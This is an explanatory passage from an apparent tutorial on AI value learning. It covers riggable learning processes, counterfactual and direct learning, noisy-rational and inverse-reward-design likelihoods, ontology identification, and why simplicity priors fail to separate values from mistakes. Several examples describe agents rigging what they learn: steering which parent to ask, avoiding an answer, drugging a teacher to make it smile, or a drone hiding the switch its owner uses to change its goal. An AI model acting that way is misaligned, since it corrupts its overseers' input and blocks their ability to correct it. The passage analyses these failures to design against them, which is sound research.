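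Sometimes the larger set must include impossible environments. If the parents write down their answers first, and the child sees both after choosing whom to ask, the child then knows which of the four real environments it is in, and the averaging no longer works. The proof then adds twelve environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. For the chess player, the proof requires worlds in which deciding to swap changes how the coin lands, and one solution gives a non-zero utility function only to those worlds. The theorem shows that the agent acts as if it were learning a fact about its environment, but the designers may not believe or care about that fact.

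### Losing by every candidate's standard

A riggable process can make an agent do worse according to every candidate utility function. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers the score by 1 under both utility functions. Asking her then scores 9 by the banker function and 0 by the doctor function, while asking the father scores 10 and 1. Asking the father is better under both functions, but the child would then end up with the doctor function and get 1. It asks the mother instead because it would then end up with the banker function and get 9.

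Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* if some other policy is sure to score higher under every candidate. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. If policy A is sure to beat policy B under every candidate, then each candidate has a threshold above any score B might get and below any score A might get. In an unriggable process, the expected final mix of candidates is the same under both policies. Averaging the thresholds according to that mix gives a number below A's value and above B's, so B can't be the best policy.

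They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its candidates would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each candidate with another utility function in a way that respects weighted averages. If a process is riggable, there must be some point at which two actions, a and b, lead to different expected mixes of candidates. The proof chooses new functions that all score b exactly 1 higher than a:

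| | Score for a | Score for b |
|---|---|---|
| By the mix expected after a | 1 | 2 |
| By the mix expected after b | −1 | 0 |

The agent evaluates each action by the mix of candidate utility functions it would hold after taking that action, so a scores 1 and b scores 0. It chooses a, even though b has higher utility under every candidate.

A riggable agent won't necessarily sacrifice value, because its particular candidate utility functions may not lead it to. But a designer who keeps a riggable learning process has to check those functions, because the process doesn't prevent a sacrifice.

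### Learning what would have happened

The values in Bostrom's sealed envelope were already written down. If designers tell an agent to maximize the utility function that somebody put in an envelope an hour ago, and the agent follows the instruction properly, its learning process is uninfluenceable. If they instead specify the function that will be in the envelope in an hour, the agent can write its own. Armstrong and colleagues propose a third instruction, which is to maximize the function that *would have been* in the envelope in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put a message in the envelope, but it learns nothing by doing so about what people would have written if it had stayed off.

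The same method makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy, π₀, which the agent doesn't have to follow. For each environment μ, they define

P(U | μ) = Σ_H P(H | π₀, μ) · P(U | H)

This construction applies the original learning rule to the histories that the default policy would have produced in environment μ, so the result depends only on μ. The agent can then follow any policy, and it uses Bayes' rule to work out which environment it is in. If the child's default policy is to ask the mother, the correct function is the one she would have named if asked.

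*Learning and manipulating learning* uses a riddle about two guards, one of whom always lies, to show that an uninfluenceable process can still learn the wrong thing. An AI wants to know whether humans prefer cake or death. It could immediately ask a guard at random and take the answer as true. This process is uninfluenceable because it reveals something about the guards that was already true, but the AI may end up obeying the liar. Alternatively, the AI could first find out which guard is honest, and ask that one only when it is sure. This process is riggable. If the AI is almost sure that the red guard is honest and would say "cake", but finds death easier to bring about, it can walk away before it becomes certain or force the guard to say "death". The counterfactual version uses what the honest guard would have said if the AI had asked immediately.

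*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes two ways to make a process uninfluenceable, counterfactual learning and direct learning. In direct learning, the agent tries to maximize the function its user intends and treats what the user supplies as data about that function. In both designs, the data can affect the agent's score only through the agent's actions. Corrupting the data would leave the agent worse informed about its goal without changing the goal. Direct learning needs no default policy, but it needs a rule relating the user's words and actions to what they intend.

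*Value learners & wireheading* suggests a cruder version, in which the agent predicts changes to its utility function with a model that leaves out any effect its actions might have on those changes. The post says that this model "doesn't have to be right, it just has to exist", but also that the result seems like a strange kind of doublethink.

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make a process unriggable by algebra alone, adding a correction to the utility functions after each action to keep their expected average the same. The corrected functions can be odd. In one example, with original functions R and R′, the agent may end up maximizing 1½R − ½R′. It would then gain from lowering R′, which neither original function rewards.

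### A child in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues compare the child's original rule with the counterfactual version in a simulation on a four-by-three grid. The agent starts with its father one square west, its mother two squares east, money one square north and a stethoscope one square south. The banker function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both deduct 0.1 per turn. The agent asks a parent by entering their square, and the first answer is final. Until it asks, each function has a probability of 0.5. An episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, or walks into a wall.

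The standard agent uses this rule unchanged. The counterfactual agent has a default policy of walking east to the mother, so the correct function is whichever one she would name. Both agents learn by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error. There are 36 states, one for each combination of the twelve squares and three possible beliefs (banker, doctor or undecided). The researchers ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each setup. The table gives the value of the policies the agents learn, using the mother's answer as the true standard.

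| What the agent believes at the start | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, true value | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

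When the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the standard agent asks the mother even though it already knows her answer, because the banker function gets probability 1 only after the visit. Walking to her and back before collecting the money takes five turns instead of one. The counterfactual agent goes straight north. Both utility functions rank the shorter route higher, so the standard agent is sacrificing reward with certainty, here without any relabelling.

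When both parents will say "doctor", the standard agent chooses not to ask, as in the foreseen version of Cake or Death. An answer would leave it with the doctor function, under which it can get only about 1. Instead, it goes for the money while still giving each function a probability of 0.5, and values this choice at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. The agent knows that either parent would name the doctor function, under which the choice is worth −0.1.

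When all four combinations are equally likely, the process is unriggable, and the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. It expects 9.7 if he says "banker" and 0.7 if he says "doctor", for an average of 5.2. But half the time the mother would have disagreed, and the agent then collects the wrong object and gets −0.3, so the true average is 2.45. The agent doesn't prefer either answer. It asks the father to save two turns of walking, worth 0.2, and loses more than half of the true value it could have had.

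Anyone can check these values by hand. The simulation also shows that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the evasive policies without being programmed to evade. It can't show that the mother should be the benchmark. If the father were the benchmark in the third case, the standard agent would actually earn its 5.2, and the counterfactual agent would drop to 2.25 by the same arithmetic.

### What designers have to settle in advance

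Designers who use the counterfactual method must therefore pick the right source and the right default policy before they turn the agent on. If the mother would have given bad advice, the child will follow it, and the father can't overrule her. The agent also has to estimate what would have happened under a policy it may not be following. This is easy in the grid, where the agent can walk over and ask. Working out what people would have written in an envelope in a world without the agent is likely to be much harder, especially after the agent has changed much of the real world.

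An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process can still have reasons to manipulate people other than to change what it learns. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines an agent that is certain from the start that the correct utility function measures how much its teacher smiles. No action changes that probability, so the process is both unriggable and uninfluenceable. The agent still has a strong incentive to drug the teacher and would press the magic button. The commenter concludes that the definition needs further constraints that separate the teacher's mind from the rest of the environment. The problem in this example is the candidate utility function rather than the learning process, but the teacher is still at risk.

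The most serious drawback of an unriggable learning process may be that designers can't easily change their minds. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Suppose the drone's owner keeps a switch that changes its goal from speed to quiet, and the drone scores higher when its goal is speed. The owner will flip the switch after a noisy flight, so the drone has reason to fly while the owner is out, or to hide the switch. Armstrong and colleagues hope later research will find a process that is almost unriggable but easier to modify.

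Armstrong had earlier proposed a different way to allow changes, which gives up probabilities over candidates altogether. The agent maximizes one utility function, u, until it receives a signal to switch to another, v. Its utility function then becomes

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch)

The two added terms are constants that compensate the agent for the change. If it expects a utility of 3 from keeping u and 1 from switching to v, it gets an extra 2 when it switches. It therefore expects 3 either way and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the signal. But the agent doesn't plan for the goals it will have later. Armstrong acknowledges that it would sacrifice anything it might value in the future for a tiny gain under its current utility function, and that it might not bother to maintain the equipment that receives the signal.

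## What makes an observation evidence about a utility function

An agent that treats people's words and actions as data about the utility function they intend needs a rule connecting that behaviour to the utility function. Scientific hypotheses come with such a rule because they predict observations. For example, a theory of gravity predicts how long a dropped ball takes to reach the floor, so a stopwatch reading can count for or against it. A utility function only ranks outcomes, so it predicts behaviour only when combined with a claim about people. If people tend to complain about what they dislike, for instance, the candidate "quiet matters most" predicts that the drone's owner will complain about a loud flight.

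Bayes' rule for an observation o is

P(U | o) ∝ P(o | U) · P(U)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The claim about people goes into the likelihood, P(o | U). Designers who have written a joint prior over environments and utility functions have already chosen a likelihood, perhaps without noticing, because for any fixed series of actions by the agent

P(o | U) = Σ_μ P(o | μ) · P(μ | U)

An owner's complaint about loud flights is evidence that the quiet candidate is correct if the owner complains in most environments where the designers declared that candidate correct, and in few of the others.

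*Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, gives the example of an owner who calls some of an AI's actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner wants to hear the word. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something else it cares about, so it gains nothing by tricking the owner into saying it. A commenter objects that torturing the owner until they say "friendly" is a valid generalization from the examples. Whether the objection holds depends on the likelihood the value learner uses. Suppose the likelihood gives the word a probability of 0.9 after a friendly act and 0.1 after any other. A value learner that extracts the word by threats counts it as 9 to 1 evidence that threatening people is friendly. If the likelihood instead gives the word a probability of 1 whenever the owner is threatened, whether or not threats are friendly, the value learner learns nothing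 from hearing it.

### Labelled outcomes

People can tell the agent directly which outcomes are good. A simple rule assumes that their labels agree with the intended utility function except for occasional slips, which have probability ε:

P("good" | x, U) = 1 − ε if U rates outcome x as good, and ε if it doesn't

With ε = 0.05, each label multiplies the odds of a candidate that agrees with it over one that disagrees by 0.95/0.05 = 19. But if two candidates agree on every labelled outcome, no number of labels will change the odds between them.

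Soares retells a machine-learning parable about an algorithm meant to spot tanks hidden among trees. The photographs without tanks were taken on a sunny day and those with tanks on a cloudy one, so the algorithm learned to recognize brightness. It did very well on test photographs from the same two days but badly on new ones. Similarly, the labels in Soares's example of the animatronic figures don't distinguish "happy people" from "human-shaped things that look happy", so which is more probable depends on the prior. If the designers choose a prior that favours short descriptions, as AIXI's does, "human-shaped things that look happy" may start out far more probable, and it will stay that way until somebody labels an example containing animatronic figures.

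Asking the operators, as Soares suggests, helps only if the system knows which gaps matter. He imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and does not ask whether the happy people need brains until long after the programmers have lost interest.

The rule also assumes that the labeller knows what happened. The operator in Soares's earlier story would label the abandonment of their friend "good" because they believe that the friend is safe. With ε = 0.05, that label would be 19 to 1 evidence for candidates under which abandoning friends is good.

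### Choices by a noisily rational person

Labelling is laborious, but people make choices all day. The usual rule treats a person as *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose better options more often but may choose any of them. If somebody picks c from a set of options C,

P(c | U) = exp(β · U(c)) / Σ_{c′ in C} exp(β · U(c′))

where exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The number β measures how reliably the person picks what they want. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows, the probability of the best option approaches 1. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula by supposing that a person's choices fall short of the best option by a certain amount on average, and otherwise assuming as little as possible about them.

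Suppose the drone's owner picks the slow flight over the fast one. As before, the fast flight scores 10 and the slow one 3 if speed matters, while the fast flight scores 2 and the slow one 8 if quiet matters. Both candidate utility functions start with probability 0.5.

| β | Probability of picking "slow" if speed matters | Probability of picking "slow" if quiet matters | Posterior for quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
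| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.0009 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

With β = 0.1, an owner who cared about speed would still pick the slow flight a third of the time, so the choice is weak evidence. With β = 1, such an owner would pick it less than once in a thousand times, so the drone is practically certain that the quiet candidate is correct. The assumed value of β can change what the drone does next. On a trip three times as long, suppose the speed candidate assigns 30 to the fast flight and 9 to the slow one, while the quiet candidate still assigns them 2 and 8. After seeing the same choice, a drone that assumes β = 0.1 expects 11.5 from the fast flight and 8.3 from the slow one, so it flies fast. A drone that assumes β = 1 expects 2.0 and 8.0, so it flies slow.

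The formula assumes that people's mistakes are random, and that the worse a mistake is by their own standard, the less often they make it. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the Alignment Forum, give cases where this assumption fails. If somebody walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed may conclude that they wanted a walk. If somebody keeps forgetting their passwords, the learner may conclude that they enjoy resetting them. When a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, it isn't clear that the reflex is a choice at all. A learner that uses ready-made software to recognize actions in video relies on that software to settle whether it is, and can't check the answer because it never observes the mental process behind the blow.

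### What the person could have done instead

Jeon and colleagues extend the choice formula to many other kinds of behaviour. For each kind, the designers specify which options the person had and which behaviour, scorable by a utility function, each option represents.

| What the person does | Options the rule assumes | What the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Every possible way of acting | What they did |
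| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it alone | The robot staying where it is from then on |
| Punishes the robot | Rewarding or punishing it | What they had expected the robot to do |
| Leaves a carpet untrodden | Every state the room could be in | Any past behaviour that would leave the room that way |

The rule for punishment reflects studies in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did compared with their expectations.

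Instructions can be treated the same way. An instruction stands for all the behaviour consistent with it, and the formula uses the average utility of that behaviour. A robot told "do not go into the water" could obey by never moving, but a speaker who wanted that would have told it to stay still.

What an agent should infer from an instruction depends heavily on what else the speaker could have said. Suppose the owner tells the drone "don't fly over the garden", which leaves it free to take the street or stay at home. One candidate utility function gives 10 to a delivery by the street and 0 to anything else, and the other gives 10 to staying at home and 0 to anything else. Each has a prior probability of 0.5, and β = 1. The instruction is worth 5 on average under either candidate. If the owner's only alternative was "stay at home", the probability of the delivery candidate rises to 0.993,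 because an owner who wanted the drone at home would almost certainly have said so. If the designers add "take the street" to the owner's alternatives, the same instruction leaves the probability at 0.5, because an owner who wanted the delivery would almost certainly have said that instead.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that an unseen set of options is risky because the designers may get it wrong. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a learner that wrongly thinks a person could have done something may conclude that the person cares a great deal about not doing it.

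### A designer's reward function as a clue

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply this reasoning to the designers themselves. A designer who writes a reward function r has probably made sure that it produces good behaviour in the situations they had in mind, though perhaps not in others. The agent should therefore treat r as evidence about the intended function U:

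P(r | U) ∝ exp(β · E[U | r, training environment])

Here E is the average utility, according to U, of what a robot pursuing r would do in the training environment.

In their example, Alice writes a utility function for a robot that should cross dirt and grass to a target, keeping off the grass where possible. She forgets that there might be lava. Because her training map contains none, she was equally likely to write this function whether or not she minds lava, so the robot remains as uncertain about lava as before. The researchers tested the method in simulation on grid maps that were 5% lava. Robots using it entered lava on fewer runs than robots that took Alice's function literally, even when Alice had no direct measure of terrain and the robot had to work from 50 numerical features of each square.

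The robots in the experiment avoided the lava because they drew a sample of candidate utility functions and planned for the worst of them. Uncertainty alone would not have kept them off it, because a value learner with nothing left to learn acts on the mean of its candidates. If lava is equally likely to be good or bad, and by the same amount, such a learner drives straight through. Planning for the worst candidate also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as the giant pot of gold in the researchers' example.

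The rule misleads the robot if Alice's map did contain lava and she failed to notice the robot driving through it. The robot then treats her leaving lava out of the function as evidence that she doesn't mind it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their model of designers' errors is simple and leaves out systematic ones. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate function for each of several environments and treats each function as a further observation. This should help with anything that appears in at least one of the environments. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the candidate functions needn't be the same as those a designer could have written, so the method can in principle recover a goal that nobody could write down.

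### Whether value learning only moves the problem

The designers had to supply all these rules, which suggests that value learning moves the problem of specifying a goal into the likelihood without solving it. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post about learning a utility function from human behaviour, makes the case informally. How to interpret data about people isn't an objective fact that a machine can simply learn, so somebody has to specify it, and will get it wrong. In steps, the argument is:

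1. A utility function alone predicts no observations, so a value learner needs a likelihood.
2. The designers choose the likelihood, or a procedure that produces it.
3. Different likelihoods can lead from the same observations to different final utility functions.
4. No observation corrects the likelihood unless a further rule says how, and the designers choose that rule too.
5. An error by the designers can therefore pass into the final utility function, and no amount of data is sure to remove it.

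Steinhardt and Evans illustrate the third step with a simulation of a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task. Working lowers the person's utility by 1, and finishing brings an unknown benefit that is slightly smaller the later it comes. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but this person waits until the last day. A learner that assumes noisy rationality is very confident after six days that the person doesn't care about the task. When the person finally does it, the learner attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of the benefit returns almost to where it started. A second learner allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to immediate unpleasantness, and never becomes confident that the person doesn't care.

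The fourth step is the most contentious, because one might expect a bad likelihood to produce bad predictions. Steinhardt and Evans give a reason to doubt this. If somebody does a boring job for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100, a learner that thinks they enjoy boring jobs predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days, while a learner that understands the plan but gets a few details wrong may predict less accurately.

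To set aside the problem of prediction, the researcher Paul Christiano supposes that the agent has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The agent must then find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thinks this "easy goal inference problem" remains wide open. A perfectly accurate model of the person only lets the agent imitate them. To do better, it has to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, so Christiano calls the model of errors "the main affair".

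### Whether a rough human model is enough

One reply is that a model of how people choose, such as the one-line noisy-choice formula, is much easier to write than a list of everything they care about. Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they work for designing a city. He thinks describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is probably no easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

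Designers may not need a complete model if small errors in the likelihood cause only small errors in the result. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one theorem against this hope and one for it. When actions vary continuously, they can always construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose goals the learner gets badly wrong. The construction is contrived, since it alters the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. The favourable theorem describes a reward function by a list of numbers θ and gives the bound

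average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · D

D measures how far the person's behaviour is from the model's predictions, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c is positive if the probabilities respond smoothly enough to changes in θ. Roughly, this means that somebody who prefers chocolate to vanilla doesn't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. If c = 0.5 and D = 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04. Small errors in the model didn't produce large errors in the inferred reward in tests on grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, with simulated biases and real human demonstrations.

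This is encouraging, but designers can't calculate D from behaviour alone, because it depends on the model's predictions given the intended reward function, which is what they are trying to find. A small error in θ may also matter a great deal in a new environment, since some environments greatly magnify small differences between reward functions. Hong and colleagues measure error in θ for this reason.

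Some errors in the likelihood are harmless given enough data. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of the paper of the same name, reports that a learner using the noisy-choice formula with the wrong β still ends up ranking all policies correctly. Doubling β has the same effect on predicted choices as doubling every utility, so the learner gets only the scale wrong. This assumes that its candidates include the rescaled functions, which isn't true of the drone's two candidates. The learner has no such guarantee if it is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future or how actions change the world. The paper's theorems don't distinguish trivial errors in the learned function from disastrous ones, so they don't show how much harm such a mistake would do.

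Researchers can also improve the rule. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) deals with people who have false beliefs about their environment. It assumes that someone comparing two unfinished courses of action values each by adding the rewards along it to what they believe its end point is worth. In a simulation, two people with the same reward function but different beliefs chose this way, and the learner recovered the reward function from either set of choices. But the learner was given the rule that generated those choices, and real people may use a different one.

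### Making the agent uncertain about the rule

Designers who doubt their likelihood can give the agent several, written m, and have it update on pairs:

P(U, m | o) ∝ P(o | U, m) · P(U, m)

The learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting did this by inferring the degree of discounting and the amount of noise together with the benefit of finishing the task. The method can correct a mistaken likelihood if the true one is on the list and predicts different behaviour. But this formula is itself the "further rule" of the fourth step, and the designers still choose the list and the prior over pairs.

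Sometimes repeated observations cannot reduce the agent's dependence on its prior over the owner's possible errors. Suppose the owner always tries to select the flight they want but may have the "fast" and "slow" icons mixed up. The designers give a mix-up a probability of 0.1, and the two candidate utility functions, one favoring quiet and the other speed, each start at 0.5. The owner then presses "slow" a thousand times. Either the owner wants quiet and reads the icons correctly (prior 0.45), or they want speed and have the icons mixed up (prior 0.05). The first press raises the probability of quiet to 0.9, and the later presses leave it there because each is equally likely under both explanations.

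*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) tests whether a learner can discover people's biases from data. Any behaviour could reflect either a goal or a bias, so the learner is given information beyond the behaviour itself. In one version, it first watches people do tasks whose rewards it knows. Even with this information, the researchers found the problem very difficult, and learning the biases brought only some benefit.

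### Combining different kinds of evidence

Evidence of another kind can break the tie between the icons. Suppose the owner also remarks that a fast flight was too noisy. They would say this with probability 0.9 if they want quiet and 0.2 if they want speed, so the probability of quiet rises from 0.9 to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.02), or about 0.98. Jeon and colleagues give the general rule that if the observations are independent of one another given the utility function, the agent multiplies their likelihoods.

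Independence is a strong condition, because a single false belief can affect everything a person says and does. One of Steinhardt and Evans's examples is somebody who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. They might buy it, praise it and ask for more. If the agent assumes they know the drug is useless, it may consider each of these three actions ten times as likely from somebody who likes taking the drug as from somebody who wants to get well. Multiplying the three ratios gives odds of 1,000 to 1 for the wrong utility function, even though all three actions result from the same false belief that the drug works. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

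The relocation argument still holds despite these replies, but it doesn't show that a good likelihood is as hard to write as a good utility function. A single rule about people can reveal goals that the designers never thought of, which a handwritten goal can't do. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one commenter proposes that the agent rely on what people say about how they want their lives to go. The post's author replies that this assumes those statements are correct, while anything else people do may be mistaken. He thinks this assumption is better than most and could work, but it could also be false. For instance, people say they want freedom from manipulation, but they might be better off if they let an AI argue with them about what they care about.

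### Diamonds and a change of physics

Every likelihood refers to things in the world, such as outcomes, people and choices, and the agent has to find these in its own model of the world. Soares shows how the agent can fail to do this even when the goal is very simple. In the example, programmers want a system to make diamond. They think of the world as made of atoms, so they label each training outcome with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They also write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's model.

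The system then discovers nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic atoms. The tool finds no carbon in this model, so every outcome scores zero. Suppose the system assigns probability 0.999 to the new physics and 0.001 to a universe in which carbon atoms are basic. Since all its actions score zero in the first case, only the second affects its choices. It would therefore give up any amount of real diamond for a slightly better result in a universe it thinks almost certainly doesn't exist.

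The tutorial *Ontology identification* defines the problem as loading a goal into an advanced agent whose representation of the world is likely to change in ways its developers didn't foresee. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* calls the diamond version still very difficult, even though the agent has unlimited computing power and a crisply defined goal. Soares suggests that whenever a system adopts a better model, it might work out again what its programmers had labelled, and so discover that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons and their electrons. He thinks this approach is promising but that formalizing it will take new ideas.

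The old labels may also leave new questions unanswered. A carbon-14 nucleus has eight neutrons instead of the usual six, and labels based only on the number of carbon atoms don't determine whether a diamond made of carbon-14 is as good as any other. *Implications of automated ontology identification* asks where the extra information would come from if a system correctly extended a narrow set of labels to cases that depend on human values. A commenter answers that it would come from an assumption about where the true boundary lies.

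The same difficulty arises with the system's model of a human. Soares notes that the system may at first represent its operator as a simple reward function, and later as a changing collection of cells, made of atoms, which arise from quantum fields. To keep learning from the operator's choices, the system has to work out which parts of that collection are the operator and which events in it are choices.

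## Inferring a person's values when their mistakes are also unknown

If nobody can write an accurate human model, the agent could try to learn both the model and the person's values from behaviour. This can fail, as with the owner who may have mixed up the "fast" and "slow" icons. However many presses the agent observes, it can't tell whether she wants the speed she selects or has misread the icons. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general, since any behaviour is compatible with any values if the agent assumes nothing about how people make mistakes.

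### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two parts. The first is a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and the person wants a high total. The second is a *planner* p, which takes a reward function and produces a policy π, the rule for what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and confusion. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the policy if p(R) = π.

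As in Christiano's easy goal inference problem, the agent already knows what the person would do in any situation, so watching the person further would teach it nothing. It only has to work out which of the pairs of values and mistakes that fit this behavior is correct.

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line. Choose the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. So knowing everything a person would ever do doesn't rule out a single reward function. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood is

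P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) · P(p)

and it has no value until somebody supplies P(p), the probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's claim that one can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

Researchers already knew that behaviour can leave a reward function uncertain even when the person is perfectly rational. They can often reduce that uncertainty by watching the person in more environments. This doesn't help when the planner, the process that turns the person's reward function into actions, is unknown, because any reward function can still be paired with a planner that produces the new behaviour.

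### Three pairs that fit anyone

Suppose the drone's owner picks the slow flight when the baby is asleep and the fast one when the baby is awake. A sensible explanation is that she wants quick deliveries but cares more about the baby's sleep. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other pairs, which they call degenerate, that fit her choices equally well.

| Planner | Reward function | What a drone with this reward function would do |
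|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Choose whatever flight she would choose |
| Fully anti-rational: always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Avoid the flight she would choose |
| Indifferent: follows her policy regardless of reward | 0 for everything | Anything, since all actions score the same |

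The first planner looks only one action ahead, but it is still fully rational here because her actual action earns the highest possible reward at every step. Under the first pair, therefore, she never makes a mistake, and if she flies the drone into a tree, she must have wanted it there.

A fourth pair, closer to the sensible explanation and more alarming, comes from reversing both the right planner and the right reward function. The reversed planner does with any reward function what the original would have done with that function's negative, so the two reversals cancel and her behaviour stays the same. On this account, she hates quick deliveries and hates the baby sleeping, but her faulty reasoning makes her keep bringing both about.

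### How much a wrong choice could cost

The *regret* of a policy is the highest expected total reward available minus the expected total the policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible in that environment.

Comparing a reward function R with its negative, −R, shows why. Suppose the possible totals under R run from −10 to 10 and the agent's policy earns 4. If R is correct, its regret is 10 − 4 = 6. If −R is correct, the policy earns −4 when it could have earned 10, so its regret is 14. The two regrets add up to 20 for any policy, because they are the distances from the policy's total to the two ends of the range, so at least one of them is 10 or more. A policy that earns 0 has a regret of 10 in either case, while one that maximizes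 R has a regret of 0 if R is correct and 20 if −R is correct.

This worst-case statement doesn't make −R likely, and hardly anyone would believe that the owner hates everything she seems to like. But the reason for rejecting that possibility has to come from something other than her behaviour.

### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't solve the problem

Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that preferring simpler pairs doesn't select the true one. Scientists usually prefer the simpler theory when many fit the same data, and an agent could do the same by giving each pair a prior weight that falls with the length of its description, as AIXI does with environments. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The proven part of their result has three steps.

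1. Take the simplest compatible pair. Applying its planner to its reward function gives π, and the instruction to do so is short. The policy therefore needs only slightly more bits than the simplest pair.
2. Each degenerate pair needs only a short instruction to build it from π. For example, the rational pair needs "give 1 if the action is the one π chooses, otherwise 0" and "take the action with the highest reward".
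3. Each degenerate pair is therefore only slightly longer than the simplest compatible pair.

Reversing a planner and its reward function also takes a short instruction, so the true pair and its reversal have nearly the same length.

The argument depends on the programming language. The true pair would be by far the simplest in a language designed to write it as the single symbol 0 and every other pair as a very long string. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by assumption. They call a language *c-reasonable* if none of the conversions they need lengthens a pair by more than c bits, and assume a language in which c is intuitively small. They think ordinary languages qualify, since finding the action with the highest reward takes little more than a loop, but acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem.

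A small difference in bits can still make a large difference in probability. If c is 20, the prior could make the true pair about a million times more likely than its reversal, or about a million times less likely. If the two were equally long, R and −R would have equal weight and cancel in the agent's effective utility function, leaving it indifferent. If the reversed pair were one bit shorter, it would have twice the weight and the agent would pursue −R. An arbitrary choice of programming language could therefore determine whether the agent pursues R or −R.

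Other measures of simplicity also fail to exclude all the degenerate pairs. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward function is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the other two, whose planners are very simple. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex still allows a combination that uses the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the rational pair in the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that counting running time as well as length doesn't help if planners can read the source code of reward functions.

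### Whether the true pair is more complicated

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is not the simplest one, though they call their case mostly qualitative. By the true or "reasonable" pair they mean one that agrees with human judgements about when people are being rational. They think such a pair must contain a great deal of information about biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of this bias would have to state how strong it is for each product and each person.

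They argue that much of this information isn't in the policy. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and people within one culture disagree about which answer to a well-known decision puzzle is rational, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument. A judgement about what counts as a mistake therefore contains information about the judge as well as the person judged. They add that thousands of years of work on rationality haven't produced a simple method for inferring values from behaviour.

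If they are right, a Bayesian agent cannot learn the true pair by observing behaviour. Suppose the true pair is 1,000 bits longer than the degenerate ones. Its prior weight is then 2^(−1000) times theirs, and because all the pairs predict the same behaviour, observing behaviour does not change the ratio.

The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A policy covers every situation a person could meet, so a plain list of it would be enormous. The shortest program for it might well compute what a person with certain goals and habits of thought would do. The indifferent pair would then have to contain that whole program, and the true pair could be at least as short. Physics seems similar. "Whatever happened, happened" is a simple law only if one doesn't count the list of everything that happened, which the usual laws compress. On the other hand, the shortest program for human behaviour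 might simulate neurons and have no part that corresponds to a reward function. Even if the objection succeeds, the reversed pair is still about as short as the true one.

### What a few assumptions can do

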